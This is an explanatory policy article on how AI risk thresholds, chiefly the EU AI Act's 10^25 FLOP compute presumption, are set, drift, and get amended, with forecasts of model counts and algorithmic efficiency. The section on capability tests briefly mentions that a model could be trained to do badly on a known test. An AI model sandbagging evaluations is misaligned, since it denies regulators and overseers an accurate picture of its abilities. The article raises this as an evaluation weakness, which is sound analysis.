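# How numerical risk thresholds in AI policy are revised

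## What a numerical threshold is and how it can change

A numerical threshold in law or policy is a value at which a rule begins to apply or becomes stricter. Legislators use thresholds in almost every field. In the United States, a business that takes in less than $500,000 a year is exempt from some record-keeping duties under federal labour law. In the European Union, an online platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the systemic risks it poses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value on some measure. The working group also points out that most risks rise gradually, so a single cutoff will leave some harmless cases just above the line and some harmful ones just below it.

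Governments and companies have written thresholds for AI since 2023. The technology changes within months, so a value that suited one generation of models may not suit the next. Someone therefore has to be able to change the value, but an easy process for doing so also makes it easy to weaken the threshold.

There are three kinds of AI threshold. Some are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

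Company safety policies mostly use capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model could do, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and the company commits to stronger safeguards once a model can do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises "if-then commitments".

US export controls on chips use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of those operations. A chip whose TPP is too high needs a licence for export to some destinations.

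Chip performance, which is a speed, is easy to confuse with training compute, which is a total number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. Running for a week at full rated speed, the chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand A100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks at that rate, but real training runs don't sustain full speed.

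### The five parts of a threshold

Heim and Koessler list five questions for anyone designing a threshold rule: which risk to counter, which models could pose it, what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. The answers to the last three make up the rule's working text. To follow how the rule changes after adoption, a reader also needs to know what evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, and who may change that threshold.

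Here are those five parts for one rule from each family. The OpenAI threshold comes from a framework reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | EU AI Act | OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself | US chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations used in training, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | Speed of AI progress | TPP |
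| Value | 10^25 FLOP | A generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A score in the export rules |
| Duty | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Halt further development | Obtain a licence |
| Evidence | The developer's own count | The company's own measurements and judgement | The chip's specifications |
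| Who may change it | The European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The company | The US Commerce Department |

OpenAI's one-fifth figure is unusual, because the "value" in a capability threshold is normally a phrase. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and eight of them got 10% or less for numerical thresholds. A typical wording was "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much uplift is meaningful. Companies have a reason to define thresholds by capability, since Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it creates. Where numbers exist, they tend to be in the tests a company runs and the scores it finds worrying. A company can therefore change what its threshold means by changing a test, without changing the wording of its policy.

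Readers of a law are most likely to overlook the evidence used to apply a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares compute rules in three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The California working group cites as a warning an earlier AI law in New York, which let each company decide whether the law covered it. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a company was breaking the law or was not covered by it.

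A formula can update a threshold's value automatically, so nobody has to remember to do it. Heim and Koessler describe, for instance, a threshold that always equals a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly defines "frontier" systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Such thresholds follow the industry rather than the danger, though, and Heim and Koessler would still let a regulator override an automatic threshold.

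### Why regulators start with compute

Compute matters to regulators only as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler reason that more training compute tends to lower a model's "loss", its error when it makes predictions. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Each of these links is loose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions could barely add or multiply until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect all-or-nothing scoring. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

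The main argument for using so rough a measure is that it is available before training. A developer works out the compute before spending millions of dollars on a training run, so a regulator can attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Compute is also easy to calculate. A cloud company already bills by the chip-hour and could in principle confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. Small organisations are unlikely to reach the threshold because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental, that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

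Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI article both argue that capability tests cannot yet serve as a legal threshold on their own, even if they come closer to measuring the danger than compute does. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift a score, and several benchmarks compete to measure the same skill. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test, and it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Both works recommend using compute as a first filter that triggers fairly light duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests. The test results then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler's more general principle is that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties.

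Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models. Some of these models need little compute, particularly in biology and chemistry. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this by setting a separate threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Improvements made after the main training run can also add as much capability as a fivefold or even twentyfold increase in compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing compute thresholds ignore the compute a model uses when it runs, even though developers can get better answers by using more of it.

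In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such later improvements to stay modest compared with the main run, and they advised regulators to count only the main run. Later developments have weakened the case for that advice. By June 2025 the California working group's reasons for never relying on training compute alone included distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another, and the shift of computing power from training to use. The working group still accepted training compute as an initial filter, and *Beyond Training* likewise treats it as a "pre-screen", which is all its defenders had asked for.

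### Six ways to loosen or tighten a rule

A rule can become weaker or stronger while its number stays where it is. Suppose a country requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to have an outside laboratory test the model before release. The country could loosen that rule in any of these ways:

1. Move the value. Parliament raises the line to 10^26, and models between the two figures no longer need a test.
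2. Replace the metric. The regulator switches from compute to annual revenue. A start-up with a huge model and no sales drops out, while a supermarket chain with a modest chatbot comes in.
3. Change the duty. The developer may now test the model itself.
4. Change who is covered. An amendment exempts models that a developer uses only inside its own company.
5. Change the evidence. The regulator used to ask for the cloud provider's records and now accepts the developer's estimate.
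6. Delay, waive or stop enforcing. The start date slips by two years, or the regulator grants every request for a waiver, or the inspectors lose their budget.

Each of these changes can go in the opposite direction, for example if Parliament lowers the threshold to 10^24 or the regulator starts to require two laboratories. The categories can also overlap. A decision to count only the main training run, and not fine-tuning, changes the quantity that the threshold applies to, though it may look like a technical note about evidence.

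Thresholds seem to account for a minority of the changes companies make to their safety policies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven AI developers' safety frameworks and sorted the changes using a similar list: scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength of obligation (from "must" through "intend to" and "may" to "recommend"), disclosure and consequence. Of roughly 480 substantive changes, only 69 fell in the category that covers when a company must test and what result counts as crossing a threshold. Language models did much of the sorting and no second person checked it independently, so the exact counts may be off, but the general picture is plausible. Some of the changes to thresholds were also easy to miss. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI accelerating research progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version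 replaced that baseline with "historical rates" and gave no figure.

Zhu's list omits delay, waivers and weak enforcement because Zhu compares texts, and such changes may leave the text unchanged. The same gap exists in public law. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI systems can recognise policy change, starts from the observation that a government may keep a document's form while changing its scope, its obligations or how intensively officials carry it out.

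### Correction, drift and erosion

Loosening a rule is sometimes a justified correction. Better evidence may show that the rule is not serving its purpose and that loosening it would fix this. Tightening a rule can be justified in the same way. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, a regulator may raise a compute threshold, or drop it, if models of that size turn out to be safe or if adequate protections appear. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise for this reason, since it covers models that regulators think might be dangerous but do not know to be.

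Suppose the drafters of the invented 10^25 rule feared that models of this size could help a novice make a pathogen. Laboratories then test forty models between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, and none gives useful help. The first model that does is larger. If Parliament now raises the line to 5 × 10^25, it loosens the rule, because fewer developers have to pay for a test. But this isn't erosion, because the original value was a mistake and the change gives up no protection that the rule was providing. This argument depends on good tests, and tests are worst at showing that a model lacks an ability. The argument may also stop holding if better training methods later give a smaller model the same ability.

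As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a training run above a fixed threshold, and a regulator may want to raise the threshold to spare them the burden of regulation. Heim and Koessler point out that the models above the old threshold are as dangerous as they were, so society accepts more risk in return for lower costs. A legislature may decide that this trade is worth making, but it should not present the change as a correction of the old threshold.

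Drift changes a rule's effect without any decision, because the world changes while the text stays the same. For example, Congress has not tied the US federal minimum wage to prices, so inflation lowers its real value every year in which Congress does nothing. A fixed compute threshold also drifts as training runs grow and algorithms become more efficient. It can drift in two directions at once, as more developers cross the threshold and more capable models become possible below it. People who prefer the weaker version of a rule only have to block the update, which attracts far less attention than repealing the rule.

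Incremental erosion is a series of small loosenings that together remove protection nobody agreed to give up all at once. In the invented country, Parliament first exempts models for internal use. A year later it lets developers choose their own laboratory. Then a two-page summary replaces the full test report, and later the threshold value doubles. Each change looks minor compared with the version before it, and each comes with an explanation. By the end the regulator learns very little about most large models, and Parliament has never voted on whether that is acceptable. Unannounced changes make erosion easier. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text uses a baseline that already includes them.

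A revision that gradually weakens a rule can have the same wording as one that corrects it. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what the rule was for, what evidence prompted the change, and how the current version compares with both the original and the previous one. Stelling and colleagues ran into this problem when Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study. Some commitments became vaguer or weaker without clear justification from the companies. The companies might have learned something, or only changed what they chose to publish, but outsiders would have found it hard to distinguish either explanation from a lower standard.

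## Why a fixed compute threshold changes its effect

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year, which increases the burden on the industry. It also protects the public less over time, because increasingly capable models can stay below it.

### More models above the threshold

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. A developer that used 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and kept to that pace would use 125 times as much in 2026. Newcomers can also afford more compute, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimated at $7 million in 2024, would cost roughly $3 million in 2026.

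Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They assume that the total compute devoted to AI worldwide grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed projection (3.4-fold) and the faster historical trend (6.3-fold), and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assume that the largest run each year uses between 5% and 50% of this training compute. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of it. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

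The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each threshold, with the 90% range in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In the median forecast, 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning also ran their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count inside the 90% range. This test is weaker than it sounds, because they built the model with data from the same years and some of the ranges were very wide.

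Later counts are a better check on the forecast. Epoch AI's list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train had 33 entries in mid-2025, when it ends, and Epoch names another 22 models that might belong on it. The forecast range for the end of that year was 32 to 64, so the count was within the range months early. The 33 models come from about a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. There is much less data at or above 10^26 FLOP, where Epoch places only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

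Epoch's list can't be used to test the forecast for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. This expectation fits the forecast, but it is not a count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The central figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

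Even the counts of existing models are rough. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers know the true figures, and in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (December 2026), Ritchie called on them to publish each model's training compute.

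The number of models above 10^25 FLOP also differs from the number that the EU would regulate. Kumar and Manning count models released only in China, and image and video generators that the AI Act may not cover. They leave out models that a second company has modified, though the Act might cover them.

Kumar and Manning get quite different results for a threshold that moves with the industry. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could hire staff for that workload. They note, though, that the merit of such a threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

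### More capability below the threshold

As algorithms become more efficient, a given capability takes less compute to reach. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it equals the original amount divided by *r*^*t*. For example, if a capability took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and the requirement falls to a third each year, it would take 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, in 2026. A developer could then reach it while staying well below the 10^25 FLOP that triggers the EU's rules.

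If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained just below 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. The largest model released in 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a developer could now stay below the EU threshold with a model more capable than any that existed when the EU chose the number.

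*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated threefold a year from the cost of running models on benchmarks, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Their estimate is therefore only indirect evidence about the cost of training a model.

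A more recent experiment suggests a slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

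| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate by | Needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2.8-fold | Epoch AI, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4-fold | Amodei, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of almost ten. Patel and Han tested models trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they warn that careful data selection may help large models less. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure. Their figure is a reason to doubt the precision of the others, but it doesn't replace them. Even at their rate, the compute needed for the capability in the example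 is well below the threshold after three years.

At the threefold rate, a legislature that wanted to keep covering this capability would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But by May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Many of them would come under the rule, and most would belong to developers with far smaller budgets than the developers the drafters had in mind. A legislature worried about burdening these smaller developers would want to raise the threshold instead. Heim and Koessler accept both arguments and conclude that the right direction for a compute threshold over time "is not obvious".

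### Whether the past trend still holds

All of these rates describe past years, and data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that the pace may have changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures its prediction error. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

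Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute, so the decline in loss should gradually slow if compute grows steadily.

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute and also when it uses better methods. A chart of loss against time does not separate the two, so it does not show that algorithmic efficiency is now improving seven times as fast. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, its new models are further above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it mainly found better methods, other developers may soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. For illustration, if the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year for two years and then tenfold in the third, a capability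 that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would require about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026.

The forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, since the code sample was small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into units during the period.

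The catch-up explanation seems more likely because it accounts for the flat years as well as the steep ones. It still poses a problem for anyone who sets thresholds. Heim and Koessler hoped the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually, giving regulators time to respond. But if one company can save up two years of improvements and use them in a few months, a yearly average is a poor guide to when a particular capability will become available below the threshold.

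### What training compute leaves out

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of that progress came after pretraining. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

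When Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The EU counts the later stages too, so a developer can't escape its threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But total compute is still a worse guide to capability than it was when pretraining used nearly all of it. The scaling laws that justify compute thresholds describe pretraining, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one spent on predicting text.

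Replacing compute with loss would not close this gap either. Pachocki suggests loss as a basis for shared safety standards, and it has one advantage over compute, because better pretraining methods reduce it even when compute stays the same. But Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

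Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP, then distills it by training a small model on its answers with 10^24 FLOP. On the tasks those answers cover, the small model may come close to the large one. The EU's definition includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated it. A developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold must accept a weaker model if it starts from scratch, but this is much less true if it can learn from a stronger model.

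Spending more compute on answers, for example on long reasoning before a reply, changes a model's abilities without changing its training compute. Epoch AI declined to infer the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, from its benchmark scores because the extra compute used for answering had distorted the relationship between scores and training compute.

Epoch AI dates the start of faster AI progress to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini. Since then, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch also thinks o1-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put one of the two models released at the start of this period below the EU threshold.

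It is hard to say how much each change contributed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the use of more compute to produce answers all arrived within a few months. One of its four measures of progress, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### How exact a first filter needs to be

Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter need not measure risk exactly, because tests follow it. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and can then drop any precautions that prove unnecessary.

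Using the compute threshold as a filter for further testing is a good way to handle the growing number of models, provided that the duties stay light and the regulator has enough staff. It is less convincing for models below the threshold. Tests can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, but the developer of a dangerous model below it may never have to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

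A compute threshold can still give a regulator time to learn about a dangerous capability before small developers can reproduce it, because new capabilities usually appear first in the largest models, which are far above any existing threshold. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and the compute it needs falls threefold a year, other developers can reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 years. The delay is 3.3 years at Amodei's fourfold rate and 7.3 years at the rate that Patel and Han's results imply. Distillation could shorten it considerably. To keep the capability covered, the regulator has to revise the threshold within that time.

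## The EU compute threshold and the Commission's power to amend it

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). The political deal of December 2023 included the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported that Commission officials, at a press briefing on the deal, called the figure an initial threshold that they would have the power to update.

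Very few models had passed 10^25 FLOP by then. OpenAI's GPT-4 had, and Google's Gemini Ultra probably had too. The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The negotiators therefore seem to have chosen the number to separate the few strongest models from the rest.

### How a model comes under the stricter rules

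The legal test for systemic risk under Article 51(1) is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is supposed to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless the developer can show otherwise.

A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the threshold or after learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so it may receive a notification before the model exists.

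With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, including benchmark results or forecasts of them. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk rather than proving there is none. The full duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if it agrees. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

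Under the Commission's guidelines, the level of ability that counts as "the most advanced models" also changes as the industry advances. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use 10^27. The presumption applies, but if the model scores far below the leaders on benchmarks, the developer has a good case for exemption from the stricter duties. In 2023 the same model would have been among the leaders, and its developer would have had no such case. Rebuttals can therefore loosen the rule one model at a time without an amendment, but they have the same weakness as a threshold that moves with the industry.

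The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, autonomy, use of tools and number of business users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons.

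The Commission has had the power to designate models below the threshold since August 2025, but there is no clear public record that it had designated any by December 2026. In its FAQ, it tells developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that they need not notify the Commission or follow the safety and security duties unless it designates their model. The Commission must therefore find a dangerous small model without notification from the developer.

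### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The same paragraph lets it add benchmarks and other indicators.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects, or sooner if both confirm that they won't. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Either can block the act but can't rewrite it or force the Commission to propose a different one.

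The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

The objection period lasts at most six months, which is short compared with the about four years before a new frontier capability might become available below the threshold. But the preparation before adoption has no time limit, so any long delay is likely to happen then.

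A delegated act may change only the non-essential parts of a law. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP clearly qualifies, because Article 51(3) provides for such changes. The Commission's power to abolish the compute presumption and rely on capability tests alone is less certain, since the paragraph refers to amending thresholds and supplementing benchmarks. Several cities once sued the Commission over a similar limit on its powers, in a dispute about vehicle emissions.

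### What the guidelines count

The Commission can change the threshold's reach much more easily through its guidelines, which Parliament and the Council have no formal right to block. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission follows them when enforcing the Act. It opened a public consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published the final version on 18 July.

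As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The European Commission lists what to include and what to leave out.

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Making private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Making synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
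| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation |
| | Failed experiments and the training of separate reward models |

The choice of which compute to count can decide whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training text that it keeps private, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. If the developer publishes that text, then under a literal reading of the guidelines it can leave out the 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model falls below the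 threshold.

Leaving out the parent model's compute matters more, since training the parent may have taken many times as much compute as training the small model on its answers. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the developer's estimate, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second adds 2 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount and the first had no part in the additional training. It seems that neither would have to treat the result as a systemic-risk model.

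An earlier draft of the guidelines would have added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that a small company could then cross the threshold with a trivial change, and might skip minor safety fixes to avoid this. The objection was fair, and the final guidelines have no such rule. However, their one-third rule also exempts some substantial changes.

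If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is currently about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, this figure would also rise tenfold, without a separate decision.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold of their own. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. The Commission raised this figure after the consultation. A footnote explains that some of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which did not represent the models the Act was for. The correction may well be justified,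 and the Commission made it by changing one line in a document it can revise alone.

The European Commission treats every version that a company develops from one main training run as the same model. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that a release with a new name may therefore qualify for the later deadline.

### The dispute over an update

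By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported. France had an obvious interest because Epoch AI already placed Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, above 10^25 FLOP, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) noted. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the systemic-risk classification. The Commission planned to brief governments in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

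In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act. The note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether the Commission still meant to adopt those items that year. In April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

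The EU amended the Act that summer through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, but did not change the threshold. The amendments dealt mainly with other problems, such as late technical standards and AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and marks no amendment. No later delegated act appears to have changed the figure by early December.

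Meanwhile, the consequences of crossing the threshold became more serious. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, access models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). National representatives heard a review of recent technology at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 November, but the summary in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) mentions no discussion of the threshold.

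### Whether to raise, keep or replace it

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports a higher threshold. If dozens of models pass 10^25 FLOP, as forecasts for 2026 suggest, most of them can't be among the most advanced, and the presumption that they have high-impact capabilities will often be wrong. A developer must meet the full duties even while it contests the presumption. Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter that triggers light duties, but the EU's threshold triggers heavier ones. *Key concerns* recommended quickly raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP on the ground that the current figure covers less capable models than the legislators intended.

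But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't become safer when more capable models appear. Algorithms are also improving, and if their efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would now exempt models as capable as one trained in 2023 with about fifty times Gemini Ultra's compute.

If the threshold stays where it is, companies can plan around a known figure and use rebuttals to get weaker models exempted. Developers, who have the test results, must produce the evidence for a rebuttal. But the Commission must still assess every case, and LexisNexis described it as under-resourced in 2025, when far fewer models were involved. Keeping the threshold also doesn't address capable models below it.

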